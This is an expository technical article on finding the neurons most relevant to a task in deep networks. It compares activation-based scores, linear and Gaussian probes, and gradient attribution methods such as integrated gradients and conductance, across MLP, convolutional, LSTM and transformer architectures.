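# Finding the neurons most relevant to a task in deep networks, and how well the methods transfer across architectures

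## What counts as a neuron, and what it means for one to matter

An artificial neural network computes with many small numerical units, called neurons, arranged in layers. The network learns its settings from examples. Neuron-level interpretation studies what single neurons in a trained network do. Most commonly, a researcher picks one network and one task, such as translating English into French or telling whether a photograph contains a car. The researcher scores each neuron's relevance to the task, ranks the neurons by score, and then checks the ranking, usually by switching some neurons off and seeing what the network gets wrong. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), a survey of this work on language networks, lists its hoped-for practical uses: steering a network's output, reducing its biases, and cutting it down to the units it needs.

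Vision researchers were studying single units while most analysts of language networks still studied whole layers. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) examined individual neurons in translation and language models. One neuron in their English-to-French network responds to the names of months. Nine of the ten words that activate it most are months, and the other is "presidential".

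### The unit in each architecture

In its simplest form, a neuron multiplies each number in a list x by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function f to the total. The result is its activation, a = f(w·x + b), where w is the list of weights. A common choice of f is ReLU, which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero.

In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a stack of these layers. In an MLP, a neuron is a hidden unit with exactly one activation for each input to the network, and this definition is uncontroversial.

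In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, a small patch of weights slides across the picture and produces a grid of activations, one for each position. Researchers usually count the whole grid, called a channel, as one neuron because all its cells share the same weights and respond to the same pattern, although each cell is a separate unit under the formula above. To rank channels, they must then either reduce each grid to a single number, such as its average or maximum, or compare the grid with the object's location in the image.

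An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sequence one word at a time and carries two vectors along: a cell state, which serves as memory, and a hidden state, which it passes on to the next layer. For each unit, at step t,

cell(t) = forget(t) × cell(t−1) + input(t) × new(t)

hidden(t) = output(t) × tanh(cell(t))

where forget, input and output are gates with values between 0 and 1, and new(t) is the candidate content. Each of those four quantities is itself a weighted sum passed through a nonlinearity, so the "neuron" is really a small assembly. In practice it means one coordinate of the hidden state or of the cell state, followed over time, with one activation for every word. Dalvi and colleagues define neurons as the dimensions of the network's internal representation and take the hidden states. Their translation encoder, with two layers, two reading directions and 500 units in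 each, has about 2,000 of them. It matters which of the two states a study records, because a cell can hold a value that a closed output gate keeps out of the hidden state.

The two main candidates for a neuron in a transformer, the design behind current language models, are the MLP neuron and the residual dimension. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their outputs to a running vector called the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the stream after layer i as r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i), where a is the attention output and m is the MLP output. An MLP neuron is a hidden unit inside the MLP block, taken after the nonlinearity and before the weights that project the result back into the stream.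 A residual dimension is a single coordinate of r.

The simple formula also no longer describes the MLP neurons of current models. *Prox* (2026) notes that gated units have largely replaced ReLU in language models, and lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the model families that use one popular variant. In that variant, a neuron's activation is SiLU(w_gate·x) × (w_in·x), where SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the unit as two vectors that read from the residual stream and one that writes to it. Because the second factor can be positive or negative, a strongly active neuron may add its output vector to the stream in one context and subtract it in another. A score based only on large positive activations will be inaccurate for such a neuron.

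Researchers disagree about how broadly to use the word "neuron". Sajjad and colleagues use it for any single output dimension of any component, which gives 768 neurons for each layer of BERT, an early transformer for text, and 64 for each of its attention heads. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) typically reserves the word for coordinates in a privileged basis, meaning coordinates that something about the network singles out. This restriction makes sense because coordinates are otherwise arbitrary. If later layers read a vector only through weighted sums, one can multiply it by any invertible matrix, build the inverse into the weights that follow, and get an identical model in which every coordinate means something else. An activation function prevents this because it acts on each coordinate separately. By this test, the units of convolutional networks and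 the MLP neurons of transformers have a privileged basis, and the residual stream does not.

Under the narrow definition, it makes sense to ask what a neuron means, though it may not mean anything. Many published "neurons" in BERT-like models are residual dimensions instead, so a reader comparing two studies should check which kind each study ranked.

### Ranking as a search problem

Researchers can rank neurons by their relevance to a task on which they measure the network, such as translation or predicting the next word, or to a concept, which is a labelled property of the input, such as "past-tense verb" or "contains a car". In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) define the problem for concepts as finding the set of k neurons, out of N, whose activations together carry the most information about the concept. A ranking orders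 all N neurons, and its first k entries are its answer for that k. For a task, one can instead look for the set of k neurons whose removal damages performance the most.

Sometimes no single ranking gives the best set of k neurons for every k. Suppose neurons A and B are each useless alone, but the concept is present exactly when one of them is on and the other is off. Neuron C alone predicts the concept correctly 80 percent of the time. The best single neuron is C, but the best pair is A and B, so a ranking that puts C first cannot have A and B as its top two.

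Testing every possible ranking or set of neurons is infeasible. The 768 dimensions of one BERT layer can be ordered in 768! ways, a number with nearly 1,900 digits, and picking the best 50 of 2,000 LSTM units means comparing about 10^100 sets. Antverg and Belinkov call the search NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable in the worst case. They cite *Computing Optimal Subsets* (Binshtok, Brafman and colleagues, 2007), which is about preferences over sets of items in general, not neurons.

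Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) later proved results for neural networks themselves in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, which analyses multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) neuron by neuron. It is easy to find neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on every input with a given concept and stays below it on every input without, because each neuron can be checked separately. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the network's output on even one given input is NP-complete, as is finding a small set that reproduces the output on its own. The search remains hard in shallow networks, and efficient algorithms cannot guarantee a set close to the smallest one. These are worst-case results, so the search might be easier in a particular trained network, though Adolfi and colleagues interpret existing experiments as evidence against this. They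 also point out that the difficulty extends to transformers, because transformers contain MLPs.

Every practical method is therefore an approximation. Most score the neurons individually and rank them, which assumes that a group's importance follows from the scores of its members. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this assumption fails. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, six MLP neurons in six different layers raise the probability of words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Removing all six shifted the probability of the model's preferred next word by 0.42 on average, from a starting average of 0.57. Removing any one of them had almost no effect. The six behave redundantly, so a ranking by single removals would place all of them near the bottom.

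### Encoding, use and importance

People who say that a neuron "matters" may mean that it encodes a concept, that the network uses it for that concept, or that overall performance depends on it. Each claim needs different evidence.

If a neuron in a translation network has high activation for past-tense verbs and low activation for present-tense ones, it encodes tense, because its activation predicts the tense. Researchers usually show this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations. To test whether the network uses the neuron for tense, they change its activation and see whether the translation switches from "walked" to "walks" while the rest of the sentence stays the same. Even if the network does use the neuron this way, it may not be important for the task. Removing it may hardly change the translation score if other neurons make up for the loss or if few sentences depend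 on tense.

Antverg and Belinkov found that the neurons encoding grammatical attributes such as gender and number in a multilingual version of BERT overlapped with the neurons the model used, but were not the same set. They compared three ways of ranking neurons, then altered the top-ranked neurons and checked which word the model predicted. The method whose probe usually read the attribute most accurately did worse on this test than a simple comparison of average activations. That comparison was mediocre for probing but the best of the three at finding neurons whose alteration changed the prediction in the intended way.

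Dalvi and colleagues provide evidence that the neurons most relevant to a concept can differ from those most important to overall performance. They ranked the neurons of their translation networks once by linguistic concepts, such as parts of speech, and once without labels, favouring neurons whose activity closely matched that of some neuron in a separately trained copy of the network. Zeroing the top 50 neurons of the label-free ranking lowered BLEU, a standard score out of 100 for a translation's overlap with human versions, by 15 to 20 points. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Zeroing neurons in the order of the linguistic rankings had an effect between these two, so neurons that carry grammar matter to translation, but less than those found by a task-level search. A companion study, *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov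 and colleagues, 2018), also found that translation quality depends on neurons picked without labels, and that many of these capture common linguistic phenomena. The rankings can therefore differ without either being wrong.

Rankings also differ in how widely they spread a concept across neurons. Coding is focused when one neuron or a handful carries a concept, and distributed when many do. In the translation networks they studied, Dalvi and colleagues found that a couple of neurons sufficed for months of the year and fewer than ten for the end of a sentence, while nouns and verbs took several dozen. They counted each concept's top neurons until these made up a quarter of the probe's total weight, so a different cut-off would give different numbers. The contrast between concepts is more reliable than the exact counts.

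A neuron can also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in the space of activations. This is possible because a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions but for exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Researchers disagree about how badly this undermines neuron-level work, since Arora and colleagues could control subject–verb agreement in a Llama model with only about a hundred MLP neurons.

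### From units to a tested ranking

An analysis usually follows this order: choose the units and the data, score the neurons, test the ranking, and interpret the top-ranked neurons. The choice of data deserves more care than it tends to get, because a ranking depends on the inputs as well as the network. For example, a neuron that responds to months cannot score well on text without dates. For language, one must also specify the position at which to read the activation. Transformers often split a word into pieces, so Antverg and Belinkov average over the pieces to get one vector per word.

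Shilov and colleagues carried out all the steps at the largest scale. They studied the MLP neurons in 30 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, mainly using ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. They scored each neuron at the last position of a prompt by multiplying its activation by the gradient, which is how fast the log-probability of the predicted word changes with that activation. They kept the top five neurons per layer and grouped those that repeatedly appeared together. They then tested the groups on ten million new prompts using ablation, which means overwriting activations, in this case with zeros. They first ablated a group to see whether the prediction failed, then kept the group and ablated nearly all the other neurons in the same layers to see whether the prediction held. The six "an" neurons, out of 86,016 in their layers, passed both tests,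 though the second also left four generally active neurons in place.

Interpretation came last. The full group containing those six passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7 percent of which ended in "an". Studies that start from a concept instead name the property before they score anything, and they can only find neurons for properties that someone has thought to label.

Dalvi and colleagues developed their version of the procedure on two LSTM networks, a translation model with attention and a language model. In a footnote, they left the transformer, then about a year old, for future work. Their formulas can be applied to a transformer because they need only a vector of activations for each word, which a transformer produces at every layer. But each hidden unit of an LSTM passes through its own gate and tanh, unlike a dimension of a transformer's residual stream. The same calculation can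 therefore rank coordinates that the transformer's architecture does not single out.

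## Scoring neurons from their recorded activity

The least computationally demanding way to rank neurons for a concept is to run the network once over labelled inputs, record every activation, and look for the neurons whose activity follows the label. The analysis then needs only the resulting table of numbers, whatever the architecture. An input can be a word, a sentence or a position in an image. The label is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not.

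The inputs without the concept need to be chosen as carefully as those with it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a search for neurons that respond to politicians. If the negative examples are random words, a neuron that responds to any person's name will score well. If they are all names of people who aren't politicians, a neuron that responds to political content in general will also score well. Using both kinds of negatives excludes more false matches, although no dataset excludes them all.

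### Overlap, average precision and difference of means

Intersection-over-union (IoU) compares the places where a neuron is strongly active with the places where the concept appears:

IoU = (positions where the neuron is active and the concept is present) / (positions where at least one of the two holds)

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used intersection over union (IoU) to score how well each channel of an image network matches a concept. For each channel, they set a threshold that only 0.5 percent of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image. They enlarged the channel's activation map to the size of the image, marked the pixels above the threshold, and compared them with the region that human annotators had outlined for the concept. They then divided the total intersection across the dataset by the total union, and counted the channel as a detector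 for the concept if the result exceeded 0.04.

This score requires a lot of labeling because most concepts need an outline in every image. Bau and colleagues merged several annotated collections to test each channel against 1,197 concepts. For text, *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) applies the same formula with words in place of pixels, which takes less labeling because one label per word is enough.

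*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a philosophical critique, objects that the 0.04 cut-off is surprisingly low and unexplained. It is low partly because IoU is limited when a channel's active area is much smaller than the concept. If a channel is active on 0.5 percent of the area and the concept covers 5 percent, the IoU is at most 0.1, even when every active pixel lies inside the concept. Large things such as sky therefore get low scores from any channel. This makes it risky to compare IoU across concepts, but for a single concept the ceiling is the same for every channel being ranked.

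Average precision avoids the threshold by treating the neuron as a detector. The researcher sorts all inputs from highest to lowest activation and goes down the list. At each input that has the concept, one notes what share of the inputs so far have it, and the score is the average of those shares:

AP = (1/P) × Σ (positives ranked at or above i) / (inputs ranked at or above i)

where P is the number of positives, meaning inputs with the concept, and the sum runs over each positive i. If there are three positives and they land at ranks 1, 2 and 4, the score is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3, or about 0.92.

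Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, used this score to find what they call expert units. They needed only sentence-level labels. For each of 1,641 concepts, they used 100 to 1,000 sentences with the concept and 100 to 1,000 without it. Many of the concepts were word senses, such as "note" in its musical meaning. For each sentence, they took each unit's highest activation at any position. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) also selects MLP units by average precision, but uses their activations at the last position of the text. Taking the maximum detects a neuron that responds to a single word anywhere in the sentence, though the maximum tends to be higher in longer sentences. Using the last position misses a neuron that was active only earlier.

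A neuron unrelated to the concept has an average precision close to the share of positives in the data. That is 0.5 for equal numbers of positives and negatives, about 0.09 for 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, and about 0.91 for 1,000 positives and 100 negatives. *ExpertLens* (2025) counts a neuron as an expert above a threshold that varies from 0.5 to 0.9. Such thresholds are comparable between concepts only if the share of positives is the same. High scores can also arise by chance when many units are tested. Suau and colleagues scored 414,720 in one version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. With a few hundred sentences, the best of so many units will score well even if none is related to the concept, so scoring the top units again on new sentences is worthwhile.

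The simplest score is the difference of class means:

score = |average activation with the concept − average activation without it|

Antverg and Belinkov call this method Probeless because it uses no trained classifier. For an attribute with more than two values, such as grammatical case, they sum the absolute differences over all pairs of values. The method needs one label per input and takes about as long as computing the averages and sorting them.

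Anyone who reuses published code should check whether it takes the absolute value of the score, because Fan and colleagues omit it, as do Gurnee and colleagues in their detailed definition. Without it, a neuron whose activation drops whenever the concept appears ranks at the bottom, although it predicts the concept well. Average precision also ranks such neurons low unless one also scores each neuron with its activations negated.

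### Neurons on different scales

The difference of means depends on the scale of a neuron's activations. Suppose half of the inputs have the concept and the network has three neurons, A, B and C, where C is an exact copy of A. The spread is the standard deviation within each class, and the last column is the difference divided by the neuron's standard deviation over all inputs.

| Neuron | Mean with concept | Mean without | Spread | Raw difference | Standardised difference |
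|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.94 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.94 |

The raw difference puts B first, which is a poor choice. If the activations follow a bell curve, a cut-off of 0.5 on neuron A classifies almost every input correctly, while the obvious cut-off of 5 on neuron B is right only about 60 percent of the time. The remedy is to standardise each neuron before comparing means:

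z = (activation − the neuron's average) / (the neuron's standard deviation)

A and C then tie for first. Average precision avoids this problem because it uses only the order of a neuron's own activations. IoU also avoids it if each neuron has its own percentile threshold.

For a yes-or-no label, the correlation between a neuron's activation and the label equals the standardised difference of means multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of inputs with the concept. In the example, the correlation is 0.97 for A and 0.24 for B. The factor is the same for every neuron, so ranking neurons by absolute correlation gives the same order as ranking them by standardised difference.

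Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, provide evidence for preferring correlation. They ran two sanity checks on 18 scores. Starting with a concept that fits a neuron, they either deleted half of its labels at random or doubled the number of labels by adding random false ones. A sound score should fall in both cases. Correlation, IoU, average precision and two similar measures passed. The raw difference of means often failed to fall when labels were missing. AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher activation than a random negative one, often failed to fall when false labels were added.

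Rare concepts caused most of these failures. If a concept occurs once in 1,000 words, deleting half of its labels hardly changes either average, because the mislabelled words are a tiny fraction of the negative class. Correlation falls because it includes the factor √(p(1 − p)). The difference of means' insensitivity to missing labels matters when searching for the best description of a given neuron, but not when ranking neurons for a fixed concept, because the labels then stay the same. The problem of scale still affects the difference of means in both cases. In a second test, on neurons with a known function such as the output units of a classifier, correlation was the best at separating correct from incorrect descriptions. It scored 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.70 for the raw difference.

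### Linear probes and their penalties

The scores above judge each neuron alone. A linear probe considers all of them together, by learning one weight per neuron for each label and predicting the label from the weighted sum. Dalvi and colleagues built their Linguistic Correlation Analysis on such a probe. For a word with activations z, the probability of label l is

P(l | z) = exp(θ_l · z) / Σ exp(θ_m · z)

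where θ_l is the list of weights for label l, and the sum in the denominator runs over all labels m. Training minimises

loss = −Σ log P(correct label) + λ1 × Σ|θ| + λ2 × Σθ²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. The other two are the L1 and L2 penalties, which keep the weights small, and their combination is called the elastic net.

The penalties determine how the probe weights neurons that duplicate each other, such as A and C. Suppose the probe needs a total weight of 4 on their shared signal. The L1 penalty is 4 whether A gets all the weight or each neuron gets 2, so the probe may keep only one of the pair. The L2 penalty is 16 if A gets all the weight but 8 if the two share it equally. Any L2 term therefore favours an even split, so the elastic net gives A and C equal weights while still pushing the weights of useless neurons towards zero.

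If ten neurons carry the same signal and share the weight equally, each gets a tenth of it, so a weaker neuron without duplicates can rank above them all. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, suspect for this sort of reason that ranking neurons by weight is less robust than ranking them by how well a set of them predicts.

Few neurons in real networks are exact copies of each other, but many are close. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined a claim that a few MLP neurons in language models detect hallucination, meaning confident false answers. The detection result replicated, but 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, had correlations above 0.7 in absolute value with other features. The selection was only moderately stable when repeated on resampled data, and sparse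 and dense rankings overlapped only weakly. A sparse probe can therefore find a set of neurons that predicts well even when many other sets would be just as accurate. The paper recommends checking correlations, stability and ranking overlap, testing on a second dataset, and comparing any intervention with a baseline before claiming to have located a behaviour.

Dalvi and colleagues turn the weights into a ranking as follows:

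1. For each label, sort the neurons by the absolute value of their weight.
2. Take neurons from the top of each list until they make up a small percentage of that label's total absolute weight.
3. Append to the ranking any of these neurons that it does not contain yet.
4. Raise the percentage and repeat, until it reaches 100.

For a single label, the procedure ranks neurons by absolute weight. For a set of labels, such as all parts of speech, it puts neurons for every label near the top, even when the label is rare. Neurons added in the same round are not ranked against each other, so the size of the percentage step limits how fine the ranking can be.

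The ranking also depends on the choice of λ1 and λ2. On English part-of-speech tags, Dalvi and colleagues got 94.0 percent accuracy without penalties and 93.4 percent with both set to 0.00001, the value they used throughout. Raising λ1 to 0.001 reduced accuracy to about 83 percent. Accuracy alone is a weak guide to choosing these values, because a probe with no penalty scores highest. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), which applies the method to transformers, weighs the accuracy lost to the penalty against how much better the probe does with its top neurons than with its bottom ones.

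The scale of a neuron's activations also affects its ranking. If the activations are ten times smaller, the probe needs ten times the weight for the same effect, and the L1 penalty on that weight is ten times as large. A penalised probe on raw activations therefore tends to rely on neurons with large values. In *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021) ranked the neurons of BERT and XLNet, another early transformer, for part-of-speech tags. Standardising the activations moved BERT's last layer from contributing the fewest top neurons to being among the largest contributors, and XLNet's input embeddings from contributing none to contributing the most.

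A claim such as "grammar is in the middle layers" can thus be an artefact of scale, so standardising should be the default when a ranking pools several layers. However, Sajjad, Alam and their co-authors caution that a neuron's variance may itself be a sign of its importance to the network, and that standardising removes this variance.

### Part-of-speech tags in the translation network

Dalvi and colleagues checked their ranking on the encoder of their LSTM translation network, which has about 2,000 neurons. They trained the probe on 20,000 sentences labelled by an automatic tagger, then compared the top and bottom 10 percent of the ranking in two tests. In the masking test, they set all other activations to zero and left the probe unchanged. In the retraining test, they trained a new probe on the selected neurons alone. The table gives the accuracy for English.

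| Neurons available | Masking | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The 54-point gap under masking confirms that the procedure sorted the weights correctly, but it is weak evidence about where the information is. The bottom neurons rank low because the probe gave them tiny weights, so a probe left with only those neurons is bound to fail. It scored only slightly higher than probes that had learned nothing useful. Those probes, from the search for λ1 and λ2, had too strong a penalty and scored 14.3 percent.

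Retraining is more informative because the new probe can learn new weights for the bottom neurons. About 200 neurons that the first probe hardly used are enough to tag four in five words correctly. Many neurons carry the same information, so the first probe could tag words without relying on most of them. A neuron can therefore rank low in this method and still carry the information. The remaining gap of 8.5 points suggests that the top neurons carry more of it. Dalvi and colleagues also conclude that the information is spread across many neurons, but unevenly.

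A table that gives each word its most frequent tag, without looking at the context, gets 91.6 percent. The retrained probe does worse than this with the top 10 percent of neurons, and still slightly worse with the top 20 percent (91.2). So the 80.6 percent for the bottom neurons could mean that they encode which word it is, but little about grammar beyond that. Testing the probe only on words whose tag depends on context, such as "record" as a noun or a verb, would help show whether these neurons encode more than the word itself.

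### The Gaussian probe

Ideally, one would score sets of neurons directly by how well each set predicts the concept. A greedy search is a shortcut that picks the best single neuron, then the best partner for it, and so on. Even this is slow with an ordinary probe, because choosing 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions means training 768 probes for the first choice, 767 for the second, and more than 37,000 altogether.

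Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found a probe that needs training only once. For each value v of an attribute, such as past or present tense, they fit a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the activation vectors h of the words that have it:

p(h | v) = N(h; μ_v, Σ_v)

Here μ_v is the average vector and Σ_v the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of neurons varies together. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each value:

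p(v | h) = p(h | v) p(v) / Σ p(h | u) p(u)

where the sum runs over all values u. To get the probe for a subset of neurons, one keeps their entries in μ_v and their rows and columns in Σ_v and deletes the rest. The greedy search then adds, at each step, the neuron that most increases the log-likelihood of the correct values on held-out data.

A greedy ranking means something different from a ranking by weights. Once A is in the set, a near copy such as C adds almost nothing, so C can end up far down the list even though it is as informative as A. The search can also miss neurons that are informative only in combination. For example, two neurons might move in opposite directions when the concept is present and together when it is absent. A Gaussian probe can detect this pattern, unlike a linear probe, but the greedy search may never test the pair because neither neuron is informative on its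 own.

The method needs a fair amount of data because each value of the attribute has its own covariance matrix, which for 768 neurons has nearly 300,000 separate entries. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues dropped values with fewer than 100 distinct words and used a Bayesian prior to keep the estimates stable. Across 36 languages, about 35 of the 768 dimensions in the last layer of multilingual BERT were enough to capture most of the information the probe could find about an attribute. They preferred to measure this in units of information because accuracy can mislead. In Latin, the probe's accuracy averaged slightly over 65 percent, about the same as always guessing the most common value.

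The Gaussian probe's weakness is its assumption that neuron activity follows a bell curve, which many neurons violate. Adding a neuron can never reduce the information in a set, yet the probe's estimate of that information eventually falls as neurons are added. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) attributes the fall to this poor fit and proposes probes that share one set of parameters across all subsets of neurons. The Gaussian probe tended to be more accurate on small sets, but the new probes did far better on large ones.

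### Probes limited to k neurons

Another approach fixes the number of neurons in advance. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights. Gurnee and colleagues trained such probes on the MLP neurons of seven language models from the Pythia family, for more than 100 features of text. They used several scoring methods to choose the k neurons, then trained a new probe on only those neurons, so that every selection was tested in the same way. They evaluated the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it detects).

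| Selection method | F1, one neuron | F1, eight neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 |
| Weights of an L1 probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 |

The F-statistic compares the variation between classes with the variation within them, so for two classes it ranks neurons by a standardised difference. It does no better here than the raw difference, probably because each probe used neurons from only one layer, and scales vary less within a layer than across layers. All methods were also limited to a shortlist of neurons selected by the raw difference.

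Optimal sparse probing searches for the best set of k neurons and can prove that no other set is better. In practice the proof is limited, because Gurnee and colleagues let the search choose only from the 50 neurons with the largest difference of means, and stopped it after a minute. Two neurons that are useful only together would never reach this shortlist. For larger sets they suggest adaptive thresholding, which trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains on these, and repeats with an ever smaller k.

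Which method is better depends on the number of neurons and on the data. In the table, the difference of means is better for one neuron and the L1 probe is better for eight. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) repeated the comparison on data with correlated concepts and found the reverse, with the L1 probe better for small sets and the difference of means generally overtaking it between five and ten neurons. When concepts tend to occur together, it is safer to run both.

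Precision and recall are also useful separately, because they indicate how a neuron differs from the label. High recall with low precision means the neuron also responds to other things, either because it is polysemantic or because it represents something broader than the concept. High precision with low recall suggests the neuron represents something narrower, such as French nouns when the label was French text.

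### Which score to use, and what none of them can show

The standardised difference of means is a strong choice for a first pass over a large network, because it takes very little compute and the F1 scores from Pythia suggest that slower methods gain little. IoU is worth the extra labels it needs when the goal is to locate a concept, for example within an image. Average precision suits sentence-level labels and neurons with unusual activation distributions, since it ignores the scale of the activations and doesn't assume they are normally distributed.

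Trained probes suit questions about sets of neurons. An elastic net is better for finding every neuron that carries a concept, for instance to remove them all, because it tends to keep neurons that carry the same information. An L1 or k-sparse probe is better for finding a small set that is enough to read the concept, as is the Gaussian probe if there is enough data and the set is small. In either case, it helps to repeat the selection on resampled data. If the chosen neurons change while the accuracy stays the same, the result is evidence that the information is present, not that those particular neurons are important.

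All of these scores measure what a neuron encodes, and they cannot show, even with more data, whether the network uses it. For example, setting every outgoing weight of neuron A to zero in a network without feedback loops stops A from affecting the output but leaves its activations unchanged. Its IoU, average precision and difference of means therefore stay the same, and a probe trained on its layer gets the same weights as before.

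Gurnee and colleagues ran into this limit. They had found single neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive. When they ablated such neurons one at a time, the model's answers to questions about these facts hardly changed. They suggest that earlier parts of the network may already have computed the fact, so that the neuron only responds to it, or that other neurons may compensate for the loss.

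## Scoring neurons by their effect on the output with gradients

Finding out whether a network uses a neuron requires looking at the network's output. The direct way is to ablate the neuron and measure how much the output changes, which takes one run per neuron for every input. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B, because they treat the same MLP neuron at each position as a separate unit.

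The gradient ∂F/∂h estimates a neuron's effect on the output F. It is the rate at which F changes with the neuron's activation h. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train most neural networks, computes this gradient for every neuron in one backward pass.

### From gradient times activation to integrated gradients

The simplest such score is gradient times activation:

score = h × ∂F/∂h

Multiplying a neuron's activation h by the gradient of the output with respect to h estimates how much the output would fall if h were set to zero, assuming the output keeps changing at the same rate as h goes to zero. If the rest of the network is linear, the estimate is exact, and the scores of a layer sum to the change from zeroing the whole layer. Otherwise, the scores need not sum to that change.

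The assumption fails when the output saturates. Suppose the output depends on one neuron as follows:

f(h) = 1 − ReLU(1 − h)

Gradient times activation can underestimate the effect of setting a neuron's activation h to zero. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as h goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If h is 2, the gradient is 0, so the score is 0, even though setting h to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. The score can also be too high. If the output is ReLU(h − 1) and h is 1.1, the gradient is 1 and the score is 1.1, but setting h to zero would lower the output by only 0.1.

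Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 for a network's inputs, averages the gradient over the whole way from a baseline value h′ to the actual value:

IG(h) = (h − h′) × ∫ ∂F/∂h dα, with the gradient taken at h′ + α(h − h′) and α running from 0 to 1

In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in h gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the effect of setting h to zero. The two match because adding up the slope along a path always gives the total change.

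For a single neuron, however, the method needs several gradient computations, typically ten or more, while ablation needs only one extra run. The method saves computation when it moves all the neurons in a layer from their baselines together. Their scores then sum to the output at the actual activations minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness, but an individual score may differ from the effect of ablating that neuron. For example, if the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂) and both activations are 1, each neuron gets a score of 0.5, although removing either one alone changes nothing. This difference can be an advantage, because ablating one neuron at a time misses redundant neurons. Neuron Shapley addresses the same problem by averaging a neuron's effect over many sets of removed neurons, but it requires much more computation. Work on "knowledge neurons", MLP neurons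 that supposedly store facts, also uses integrated gradients.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, moved the input instead of the neurons. They start from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and change it gradually into the actual input x. The conductance of a neuron is the part of the output's change that passes through it:

Cond(h) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫ ∂F/∂h × ∂h/∂xᵢ dα

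The sum runs over all inputs i, such as pixels. In the integral, the first factor is the effect of the neuron on the output, and the second is the effect of input i on the neuron. The conductances of all neurons in a layer sum to F(x) − F(x′).

Dhamdhere and colleagues found this slow to compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, then proved that it equals a much simpler sum over the steps of the path:

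Cond(h) ≈ Σ (∂F/∂h at step k) × (h at step k − h at step k−1)

Conductance is therefore integrated gradients on the hidden layer, along the path the activations take as the input changes. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) notes that a neuron's activation may rise and fall along this path. The paper writes the network as F(x) = G(H(x)), where H computes the layer and G computes the output from the layer alone. The MLP neurons of one transformer layer do not fit this form, because the residual stream carries information past them, so their conductances need not sum to the total change in the output.

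A common shortcut for computing conductance averages the gradients along the path, then multiplies by the neuron's total change in activation. Arora and colleagues point out that this approximates conductance only if the activation changes at a fairly steady rate. Suppose a neuron's activation rises from 0 to 2 in the first half of the path and then stays there, while its gradient is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. Its conductance is 2, but the shortcut gives 1.

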